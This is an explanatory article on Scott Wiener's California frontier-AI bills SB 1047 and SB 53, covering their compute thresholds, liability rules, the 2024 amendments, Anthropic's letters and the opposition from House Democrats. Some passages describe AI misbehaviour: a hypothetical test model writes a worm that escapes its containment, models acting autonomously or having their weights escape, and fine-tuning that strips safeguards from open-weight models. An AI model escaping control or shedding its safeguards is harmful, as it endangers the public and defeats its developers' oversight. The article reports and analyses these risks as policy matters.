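# Scott Wiener's path from California SB 1047 to SB 53

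## Scott Wiener, frontier AI models and how California makes law

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two California bills on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models, SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models legally responsible for failing to guard against catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, mainly requires developers to publish how they handle such risks and to report dangerous incidents. San Francisco elected Wiener to Congress in November 2026.

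Wiener practiced law for 15 years, some of them as a deputy city attorney in San Francisco. He served on the city's Board of Supervisors and moved to the State Senate in 2016. He says he has passed more than 100 laws there, according to CBS News' *San Francisco state Sen. Scott Wiener announces 2026 run*. He became known for his work on housing. His 2017 law SB 35 speeds up construction in cities that build fewer homes than the state requires. SB 79, which took him eight years, overrides city zoning so that apartment buildings can go up near public transit. Mother Jones' *Scott Wiener defeated California's NIMBYs. Can he fix America's housing crisis?* (2025) recounts that the bill got through four of its six committees by a single vote and cleared the Senate in September 2025 with exactly the 21 votes it needed.

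In 2025 alone, Wiener also carried bills to stop federal agents from wearing masks, cap what insured patients pay for insulin and protect the privacy of people who undergo gender transitions. The Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) notes that some on the far right revile him for this side of his work. But his housing record is the better guide to what he did on AI, because in both cases he lost, traded away parts of the bill and came back with another version.

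### Frontier models and the compute threshold

In AI, a model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law article by Ramakrishnan, distinguishes narrow models, which do one job such as steering a car, from foundation models. Developers train a foundation model on enormous data sets that include much of the text on the internet, then improve it with further training. The same model can write software, answer customers and help with research. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time.

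Defining frontier models by what is most advanced at a given time makes a statute hard to draft. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has defined them as models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, a definition that the law firm Akin quotes in *California Senate Bill 294*. A company can't easily tell from that whether the model it plans to build next year falls under the law. Wiener's bills instead use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model, and set the threshold at 10^26.

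The number 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum per second without stopping, they would need about 400 million years to do that many, while a big data center needs weeks. An early draft of SB 1047 defined a "computing cluster" as a set of linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). At full capacity, the smallest such cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Real machines run well below their theoretical maximum, so the job would take longer.

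The argument for using training compute as a measure of risk is that models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm if it is misused or malfunctions. A company also knows its compute budget before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold leaves out startups and university labs. In July 2024, no existing model had reached the $100 million in computing costs that SB 1047 set as a further condition, according to ABC News' *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies*. Wiener told a hearing that, as far as anyone knew, the models he had in mind did not exist yet.

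Training compute is still a crude proxy. Better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations, and a smaller model might be dangerous in one field but unremarkable in the rest. The early draft of SB 1047 tried to address the first problem by also covering models that would perform about as well as those above the threshold. SB 53 only acknowledges the limitation in its findings, which are reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. According to the findings, models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and the state may then need another law.

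### Liability, duties and disclosure

Once a legislature has decided which models to cover, it has to decide what to demand of the people who build them.

It can make them pay after something goes wrong, which is called liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of someone blasting dynamite nearby. If the rubble hits you, they owe you compensation even if they took reasonable precautions. This is strict liability, which courts reserve mostly for unusually dangerous activities. The ordinary rule is negligence, under which you pay only if you failed to take reasonable care.

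A law can instead impose duties before release. A drug company must run clinical trials before it can sell a new medicine, even if the medicine would have hurt no one. The equivalent for AI would be requiring developers to test a model for dangerous abilities and put safeguards in place before the public can use it.

Disclosure laws require less of companies. Wiener wrote a California law that makes large corporations report their carbon emissions, but not cut them. The hope is that investors, customers and the press will push companies to reduce emissions. Companies sometimes resist even disclosure, arguing that the state is forcing them to speak. In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast interview, Wiener recalled a law he passed as a city supervisor that required health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks. San Francisco had to repeal it because the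 city was losing in court.

Research on liability suggests that none of the three is enough alone. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that a company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of damages does little to deter it from risking a disaster that would cost far more than it owns. Victims also have to trace their injury to a particular developer. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Rules set in advance avoid both problems, but regulators usually know less about the technology than the companies do, and their rules can fall behind it.

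Ramakrishnan argues that developers who fear lawsuits have a reason not to investigate the dangers of their own models or disclose what they find. Because the public depends on developers to discover those dangers, he thinks relying on liability alone is in some respects perverse, and he wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers are looking. If he is right, liability needs to be combined with testing and disclosure requirements, as it was in Wiener's first bill, SB 1047. Wiener later described SB 1047 to Frazier and colleagues as a liability law, which "didn't fly", and SB 53 as largely a transparency law.

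### The law that already applied

AI developers could be liable for negligence even before Wiener wrote SB 1047. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and it has no exception for software companies. Lawfare noted, while technology leaders were fighting the bill in 2024, that courts don't need a new statute to hear such a claim against an AI developer. The injured person has to prove that, more likely than not, the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a real injury.

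Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which researchers testing a new model at an AI company prompt it to create a sophisticated computer worm. The worm exploits a weakness in the company's containment, escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines around the world. The owners of those machines would have a plausible case under existing law that a careful company would have contained the experiment better.

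Deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using the model to write the worm, is a harder case. Courts will tend to ask whether the developer could have foreseen the misuse, and developers' own public warnings about it would count against them. But judges have some freedom to decide what is foreseeable, and some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse of their guns. Different states could easily reach different answers on AI. In 2024 there was little if any case law on general-purpose models. Courts have since begun to hear the first substantial batch of suits, Ramakrishnan reports, and legislatures have been paying most attention to harms very different from a mass-casualty attack, such as suicides that families blame on chatbots.

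So a safety statute would mostly clarify a liability that already exists in general form. It can specify what reasonable care requires, and courts often treat a violation as strong, sometimes conclusive, evidence of negligence. It can also authorize the state's attorney general to act against a company before anyone is injured, whereas a private negligence suit generally requires an injury.

### How a California bill becomes law

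California has a Senate of 40 members and an Assembly of 80. A bill begins in its author's house, where policy committees hear it first. SB 1047 passed two Senate committees in April 2024 (Weil, 2024, *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*). Bills that would cost the state money also face a fiscal committee. The full house then votes. Most bills need only a simple majority, and a bill that passes goes through the same stages in the other house.

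Authors amend their bills along the way, often to win a committee's votes or placate an opponent. If the second house changes the text, the first house must vote on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without his signature. The schedule can be hectic. SB 1047 was among hundreds of bills in the last week of the 2024 session, and Newsom had until the end of September to decide on them, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*.

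The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. Democrats held more than two-thirds of both houses throughout the period from SB 1047 to SB 53, enough to override Newsom, but the legislature has not overridden a governor since around 1980. A veto is effectively final, so a bill's author can only try again in a later session with something the governor will sign.

### Why a state took this on

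Wiener has always said he would prefer a federal law. He said in KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills* that Congress had "not even come close" to passing one on AI safety. Congress can displace state law in a field, which lawyers call preemption. Where it hasn't done so, states have broad authority to protect their own residents.

Semafor's *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI* points out that California had already passed laws on privacy and net neutrality, years after federal bills on those subjects had failed. Wiener wrote the state's 2018 net neutrality law, which requires internet providers to treat all traffic alike. The Federal Communications Commission had tried to scrap its own net neutrality rules and forbid the states from replacing them, but a court threw out the prohibition. In October 2025 there was still no federal statute on privacy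 or net neutrality. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that Congress had passed no significant technology regulation since about the 1990s, even when Democrats were in charge.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor in Minnesota and one of the podcast's hosts, was not entirely persuaded. He understood why a state would regulate how landlords or employers use AI within its borders. But the way a company builds its next frontier model affects Minnesotans as much as Californians, so he thought Congress should decide such questions. Wiener agreed that a working federal government would be ideal, but said that until there is one, companies that do business in California have to follow California's rules. That answers the legal objection reasonably well, but does less to address the worry that one state's legislators end up deciding for everybody. Wiener had been candid about the reach of his plans.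 He told TIME in 2023 that when California sets rules for AI, "that will have a global impact."

### SB 294

Wiener got the idea for a state AI law from AI lab employees and startup founders in his district, who asked him to talk about safety. At a series of dinners and salons, he heard a lot about what the technology might achieve, but also that the only protection against its dangers was a set of non-binding pledges from the labs. He admits that AI doesn't move voters the way housing or health care does. San Francisco is a little different, since lab employees there have stopped him on the street to thank him.

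In September 2023 Wiener published a first outline of his plan as SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act. It was an intent bill of less than three pages, which stated what the legislature meant to do but was not yet ready to move through the ordinary process. According to a press release from his office, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, developers of frontier models would test them for dangerous abilities, and would tell the state what they were testing for and how they would respond to warning signs. A reviewing body would assess these disclosures and carry out audits. Developers who failed to take appropriate precautions would face "strong liability". Cloud companies would have to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model, and the state would create CalCompute, a public computing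 cluster for researchers and smaller developers.

SB 294 left much of the difficult drafting for later. It tied its requirements to computing power but gave no threshold. Wiener told TIME that he had not decided whether companies or individual staff should be liable, and he didn't think any existing state agency could take on the job immediately.

Wiener wanted comments on the outline, and opponents of SB 1047 later accused him of listening only to the safety side. The press release gives that accusation some support. It quotes two safety researchers and one technology investor in favor, and nobody from a company building frontier models. One of the researchers was Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had advised on the bill. Wiener's office said, however, that it had consulted experts in industry as well as academia. Wiener also says that he texted the link to venture capitalists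 and senior technology people, including some he expected to dislike it, and that "you could hear a pin drop." The only evidence for this is his own recollection two years later, but a busy investor could easily have ignored a three-page outline that could not become law that year. In February 2024 he introduced the full version as SB 1047, and by his account it drew very little discussion for another three months.

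## What SB 1047 would have required, and how it was amended in 2024

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047, dated between February and September 2024. Wiener introduced the bill on February 7 as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The last version, the enrolled bill that both houses passed and sent to the governor, was called the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It still aimed to prevent AI catastrophes, but by quite different means.

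Under the February bill, a developer had to decide before training a covered model whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, meaning an ability that made one of the listed catastrophes significantly easier to cause. A developer that could do so certified it under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise it had to put safeguards in place before training began. But developers often can't tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. The June text, on the bill-tracking service LegiPlex, calls this a "limited duty exemption". By July the exemption was gone, and every developer of a covered model had the same duties.

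### Which models and which harms

The enrolled bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing would have cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, usually to make it better at a particular job, counted as a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have revised the operation thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

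The February bill had no dollar figures, so its clause on models with similar performance would have covered cheaper and cheaper models as training methods improved. The $100 million minimum training cost prevented this, but it also excluded any dangerous model trained for $90 million.

The bill defined a critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would have been a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. It also included other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill did not define "mass casualties".

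The bill did not count harm if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The words "reasonably" and "ordinary person" were added in August. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that without them a developer might have pointed to obscure virology papers that only an expert could assemble into a weapon. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supported the bill, so his overview gives supporters' case for each change.

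### What developers had to do

Before training a model, a developer would have had to put reasonable cybersecurity in place, including protection against skilled and well-funded attackers who might steal the model. It would also have had to be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. The developer would have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if a power company had come to rely on the model.

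The central document was the safety and security protocol, a written plan for managing the risk of critical harm. It had to describe the company's safeguards, its testing procedure and when the company would shut the model down. It also had to address changes people might make to the model after training, such as removing safeguards. The company chose its own tests and safeguards, but had to describe them precisely enough for an outsider to check whether it had followed them. It also had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and publish a copy. It could redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety if published, though the attorney general could ask for the full version.

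Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, pointed out in a letter that July that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted plans of this kind voluntarily. SB 1047 would have made such plans compulsory and let a court decide whether they were good enough.

Before putting a model to use, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, take reasonable care to install safeguards, and take reasonable care that people could trace the model's actions back to that model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model.

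The July 3 draft of the bill applied this ban only to commercial or public use. The enrolled bill extended it to every use except training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. A company that judged a model too dangerous to sell could not have used it to write the company's own software either.

SB 1047 would have let developers train and release models without a license or other permission from the state. Developers would have judged the risks themselves, and the attorney general could have challenged their judgment in court.

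From January 1, 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor would have been allowed to see unredacted documents, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the audit report. An executive ranked at least as high as the chief technology officer would have had to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's first release and every year after that.

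Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. An incident could be a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of the controls on it, or someone's unauthorized use of it to cause a critical harm. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run it. These events would have counted only if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so a developer would not have had to report a chatbot just for insulting its users.

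The whistleblower rules were broader than the rest of the bill. They would have barred developers from preventing employees, contractors or unpaid safety advisers from taking concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or punishing them for doing so. Whistleblowers would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the bill's safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The model did not need to be a covered one, and the company did not need to have broken any law. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and pass what they learned to directors and officers who were not implicated.

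The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to make the identity checks that SB 294 had outlined and to be able to cut customers off. It kept CalCompute, but in the final version a consortium would only have drawn up a plan for it, and only if the legislature provided the money.

### Who could sue, and for what

Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the safety rules, though an employee could ask a court for an order against retaliation. The attorney general could sue over any violation, even if no one had been hurt, but what the court could order depended on the circumstances.

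A court could have imposed a civil penalty, a fine that doesn't require a criminal conviction, only if a violation caused death, bodily injury, property damage or theft, or amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The harm did not need to reach the scale of a critical harm. For example, a penalty could have applied if weak security let someone steal a model and use it to empty a single bank account, provided the attorney general could show that the violation caused the theft.

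The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for each later violation. The calculation used average cloud prices at the time of training, so a company with its own cheaper data centers would not have had a lower maximum. It excluded salaries, data and failed experiments. The February bill had applied the same percentages to a larger base, the whole cost of development apart from labor.

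| Training compute at market price | Maximum penalty, first violation | Maximum penalty, each later violation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million |

These sums are small compared with a disaster that causes $500 million in damage. But the attorney general could also have recovered monetary damages without a cap, as well as punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. The February bill referred to damages for "persons aggrieved". The enrolled bill dropped those words and did not specify who would receive the money. Penalties would have gone into a state fund for law enforcement.

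The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, even if no harm had occurred. For example, a court could have ordered a developer that had published no protocol to write one.

A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive" under the bill, so following a good protocol would have helped a company without making it immune. A company also could not have escaped liability by making its customers sign it away or by setting up a shell company.

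Although Wiener later called SB 1047 a liability law, the enrolled bill gave injured people no new right to sue. It preserved their existing rights and remedies, so a victim would still have brought an ordinary negligence claim. The bill would have given victims better evidence for such a claim: a published protocol, an audit report and perhaps a finding that the developer had broken the statute. The February version would also have required a new state agency to draft model jury instructions for suits by people injured by a model's hazardous capability, but the enrolled bill omitted this requirement.

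### The August amendments

On August 15, as the bill came out of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Wiener announced a large package of changes. The new text appeared on August 19, and another version followed on August 22.

One amendment replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a long-established legal standard. The July draft required a developer's protocol to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The enrolled bill required the protocol to describe precautions that would satisfy a duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model. Suppose a developer ran every test known at the time, but its model later helped people design pathogens. Under the enrolled bill, a court would have looked at how the developer behaved, rather than at how well the protocol supported confidence in the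 model's safety, which is harder to defend after the model has proved dangerous.

The difference between "reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care" may have been smaller than it sounded. Under the July draft, reasonable assurance already did not mean full or even practical certainty. The bill also kept its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and that ban did not mention care. Developers mainly gained a more familiar standard, since judges and company lawyers could have consulted a long line of negligence cases.

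In August, Wiener also removed the penalty of perjury. Earlier versions would have required executives to certify compliance under that penalty, so a knowingly false certificate could have led to a prosecution. The enrolled bill instead required a signed "statement of compliance" and created no new crime. Calvin adds that existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies would still have applied.

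The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have collected developers' certificates, issued safety standards, advised the attorney general on violations and charged fees to cover its costs. They moved three of its duties to the Government Operations Agency: updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. They kept the Board of Frontier Models, which would have supervised the division, and expanded it from five members to nine, with new seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The board would have had to approve the agency's rules and guidance before they took effect.

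The amendments changed when the attorney general could seek penalties and injunctions. Under the July draft, a court could impose a civil penalty for any violation from 2026 on, even if no harm had occurred, but could issue an injunction only if there was actual harm or an imminent risk of it. The amended bill required harm or imminent risk for penalties and dropped the explicit condition on injunctions. The attorney general could therefore no longer seek fines over a defective protocol that had caused no harm and posed no imminent risk, but could go to court to have it fixed.

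Calvin describes the new injunction rule as a simplification. He argues that the bar would have stayed high because California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The amendments also removed the explicit references to shutting down or deleting a model, though a court could still have ordered "any other relief" it thought appropriate. On balance, the amendments weakened the attorney general's position, because a company has more reason to worry about a fine of 10 percent of the cost of a training run than about an order to revise a document.

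Other changes were more practical. Developers could record specific tests before releasing a model instead of listing them before training it. They would have had to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, which under the July draft would have gone to the Frontier Model Division. The amendments also dropped the requirement to publish uniform prices for access to models and cloud computing, which had little to do with catastrophes.

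A few changes made the bill stricter. The July draft did not require audits until 2028, but the enrolled bill required them from 2026, set binding rules for auditors, and fined auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings. The amendments still weakened the bill overall, as *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) reported, but the state got more outside checking in return for giving up some of its power to punish developers.

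### Anthropic's letters

Anthropic, one of the few companies the bill would have regulated, proposed many of the August changes. In a July 23 letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the company said it did not support the bill as it stood but would if Wiener made all of its proposed amendments. If he made only some, it might or might not support the bill.

Anthropic agreed that frontier developers should have safety protocols and be honest about them. It objected to the state judging whether a protocol was good enough before anything had gone wrong. Its executives had spent months writing the company's own policy, and even they found many ambiguities when applying it to a single product launch. A new state office with no experience of building frontier models could therefore easily enforce the wrong precautions. Anthropic wanted the law to focus on deterrence.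 Companies would write and publish whatever protocol they thought best, and would share the liability if a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe.

In its letter, Anthropic contrasted AI models with laptops. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, nobody blames the manufacturer, because it had no realistic way to prevent this. But Anthropic argued that a developer can in principle train an AI model to refuse. The company, which builds such models itself, therefore conceded that developers have a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it, even when somebody else commits the crime.

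The weakness of Anthropic's proposal is that it relies on punishing companies after the event. Anthropic suggested that honest skeptics of catastrophic risk could decline to guard against it "at their own peril", but this would also endanger other people, and a bankrupt company can't compensate the victims of a bioweapon. The proposal did let the state act early against imminent catastrophic risks, but the state would have had to notice them without the audits that the bill required.

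Wiener took up some of the requests and left others:

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the enrolled bill did |
|---|---|
| Treat the quality of the protocol as a factor in judging reasonable care | Yes |
| Remove perjury | Yes |
| Remove the uniform pricing rules | Yes |
| Limit action before harm to missing, ignored or misrepresented protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly: penalties required harm or imminent risk, but injunctions could address any violation |
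| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds | Partly: no division, but the agency could also lower the compute thresholds, issue guidance and bind auditors |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights with secure storage of a few copies | Partly: no explicit power to order deletion, and no mention of secure storage |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Partly: more than $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
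| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | No |
| Remove the checks on cloud customers | No |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | No |
| Protect only direct employees who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | No, though contractors could rely on the developer's internal channel |

Wiener told Zeff that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. In an August 19 letter, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw substantial problems.

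In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, placed the amended bill halfway between the original and what the company had asked for. Anthropic (2024) now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It thought that companies like itself could manage the burden, and liked that the bill would stop developers from misleading the public about their safety practices. It also warned that AI systems might allow serious misuse in as little as one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time.

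Anthropic still worried that enforcement before harm might return indirectly. The agency's safety guidance was not binding, but its rules for auditors were, and auditors had to check compliance with all the duties, including the duty of reasonable care. An auditor might therefore tell a company what reasonable care meant long before a court did. The company did not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but it had to publish the report, and it would be risky to ignore criticism that the attorney general could read. Anthropic also called the attorney general's power to seek injunctions a "vector for overreach", though it thought sensible officials could avoid the problem.

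The letter partly blamed the bill's supporters for the opposition, saying they had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late. The pricing rules, for example, were in the bill from February to August, annoyed companies and would have prevented no catastrophe.

### Open-weight models and fine-tuning

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and change the model. These open-weight models are useful to researchers and small companies that can't afford to train their own. But a developer can't monitor what people do with the copies or recall them, and someone with modest skills can fine-tune a copy so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. People who worked on such models feared that SB 1047 would make the original developer responsible for whatever others did to them.

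The February version of SB 1047 counted a model as having a hazardous capability even if the capability appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to put reasonable safeguards in place to stop people from using modified versions of it to cause a critical harm, and to set requirements for anyone who made such versions. A company that runs its model on its own servers can try to prevent misuse by monitoring for it and closing accounts, but a developer can do very little once it has published the model's weights online.

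Wiener's amendments addressed the fear in several places. They limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, so developers would not have needed to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers. They put the same limit on the duty to report incidents involving modified copies. The amended bill also specified when a person who fine-tuned a model took on duties of their own. A startup that spent $200,000 adapting an open-weight model for dentists would have had none, but a rival laboratory that used 4 × 10^25 operations and spent $40 million to fine-tune a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model, with its own protocol, audits and liability.

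The July draft had set this boundary in operations alone and let the Frontier Model Division change it after 2026. The $10 million floor added in August was permanent, and Calvin presents it as a guarantee to the open-source community. The floor would have made little difference at first. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, so anyone who reached the operation count would already have spent more than $10 million. The floor would have offered protection if a future agency lowered the operation count.

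The amendments addressed the main fear, about other people's misuse, by adding the word "materially". In the July draft, a critical harm was one that a model had "caused or enabled". The enrolled bill changed this to "caused or materially enabled", and excluded harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. Calvin gives the example of a criminal who turns a safe model into a dangerous one. The original developer is not responsible if the criminal could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch, but may be if its model materially helped him.

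So the fear was partly justified even at the end. The people most likely to misuse an open-weight model are those it helps a great deal, since a criminal who could train a frontier model from scratch would not need to download one. If a developer released a model whose safeguards anyone could remove in an afternoon, and someone then used it to make a weapon, the attorney general would have had a plausible case that the developer had failed to take reasonable care. The developer's protocol had to account for this sort of modification. The developer would not have been automatically liable, since it could argue that its testing had been careful and the risk was reasonable, but by then it could no longer change or withdraw the model.

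The bill also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It applied to harm from a covered model or a "covered model derivative". It defined derivatives as unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition leaves out a copy fine-tuned for $50,000, the kind most likely to cause trouble. A developer could have argued that it owed no duties concerning such copies. The attorney general could have replied that the original covered model had still materially enabled the harm, and a court would have had to decide.

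## Why Pelosi, Lofgren, Khanna and other House Democrats opposed the bill

Between August 7 and August 19, 2024, while Wiener was settling the last big changes to SB 1047, nine California Democrats in the US House of Representatives publicly opposed it. They had no vote on a state bill, but Newsom, a fellow Democrat, would have to sign or veto it. The nine included Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who represented San Francisco, as Wiener did.

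Members of Congress seldom comment on state bills. They can't amend anything in Sacramento, and criticizing a bill there often means criticizing an ally who depends on the same voters. According to the law firm Covington & Burling's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill*, the members' appeals over SB 1047 were rare, and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, joined in making them. There was a precedent in 2013, when a group that included Representative Zoe Lofgren urged Governor Jerry Brown to sign a bill limiting how far local police could help federal authorities start deportations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional representatives urge Brown to sign immigration bill* (2013). That bill directly affected how federal law worked in California, whereas there was hardly any federal law for SB 1047 to affect.

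### The letters and statements

Lofgren, who represents San Jose, was the first of these Democrats to object. She was the most senior Democrat on the House science committee, which has jurisdiction over AI, and House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published the letter she sent Wiener on August 7. She wrote that she rarely gave the state legislature her views but had not expected SB 1047 to move so quickly. She was sure that Wiener meant well but also that the bill would be bad for California, and she asked the legislature to set it aside for further study. Her letter already contained most of the arguments her colleagues made over the next twelve days.

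Wiener (2024) replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He wrote that he had first heard of Lofgren's concerns when the letter reached his staff, and that he found the remark about speed "somewhat puzzling". He had published his outline eleven months earlier, and the bill had since been through four policy committees, a fiscal committee and a floor vote. His timeline was correct, but by his own later account almost nobody discussed the bill until May, so Lofgren was not unusual in noticing it late.

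Ro Khanna, whose district includes Santa Clara, issued a statement on August 13, according to a U.S. Chamber of Commerce letter to Newsom. Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* reports that he warned the bill would punish entrepreneurs without addressing legitimate concerns about AI.

On August 15 Lofgren and Khanna joined Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa in a letter to Newsom. They asked him to veto the bill if the legislature passed it and acknowledged that commenting on state legislation was "somewhat unusual" for them, according to GovTech's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Wiener announced his August amendments that same day, so the eight were criticizing a text that was about to change.

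Pelosi followed on August 16 with a statement calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and "more harmful than helpful". Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* reproduces part of it. She offered few arguments of her own. She described Congress's and President Biden's ongoing work on AI, cited the two earlier letters, and referred readers to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had attacked the bill in Fortune ten days before. Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) includes her closing call for legislation that would let small entrepreneurs and academia dominate AI, "not Big Tech".

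Lofgren and Eshoo, both Democrats on the House Science Committee, wrote again on August 19, this time to State Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas. Their letter is the most detailed of those the members sent, and it takes account of the amendments. They credited Wiener with "great improvements" but still thought the Assembly should reject the bill.

Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, was one of the bill's sponsors, the California term for outside organizations that promote a bill alongside its author. The group's vice president for political affairs, Gandhi, replied to all nine members the following week in *Setting the Record Straight*. He was blunter than Wiener, accusing them of repeating industry talking points and obstructing a state while Congress was gridlocked.

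The nine opposed the bill for somewhat different reasons. Khanna stressed the burden on entrepreneurs, and Pelosi the work already going on in Washington. Lofgren's first letter was mainly about evidence. She did not explicitly ask California to leave the subject to Congress until August 19, when Eshoo joined her in the request. They also agreed with parts of the bill. Lofgren supported CalCompute and the protections for whistleblowers from the start. In the second letter, she and Eshoo also welcomed the new requirement to publish safety protocols and audit reports, because the public would learn more about frontier models and their real risks. Public reporting, whistleblower protection and CalCompute later became much of Wiener's SB 53.

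### Whether the science was ready

Lofgren's best argument was that nobody knew how to do what the bill required. Drug companies can run clinical trials because scientists agree on what a trial is, but in 2024 there was no agreed test for whether an AI model could help someone cause mass casualties. A model might pass one tester's questions and fail another's. A law that holds companies responsible for passing tests that do not exist may produce a lot of paperwork without improving safety. Lofgren and Eshoo added that researchers could not agree on definitions either, and cited a paper arguing that apparently sudden jumps in models' abilities came from how researchers had measured them.

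Lofgren also claimed that the bill required companies to follow voluntary guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. She said this guidance "does not yet exist". Gandhi called both claims false, writing that the bill did not require companies to follow NIST and that NIST had published guidance in July.

The amended text supports Gandhi's first point, since it left companies to choose their own tests. He overstated the second. NIST's publication on the misuse of powerful models was a draft, as Wiener acknowledged.

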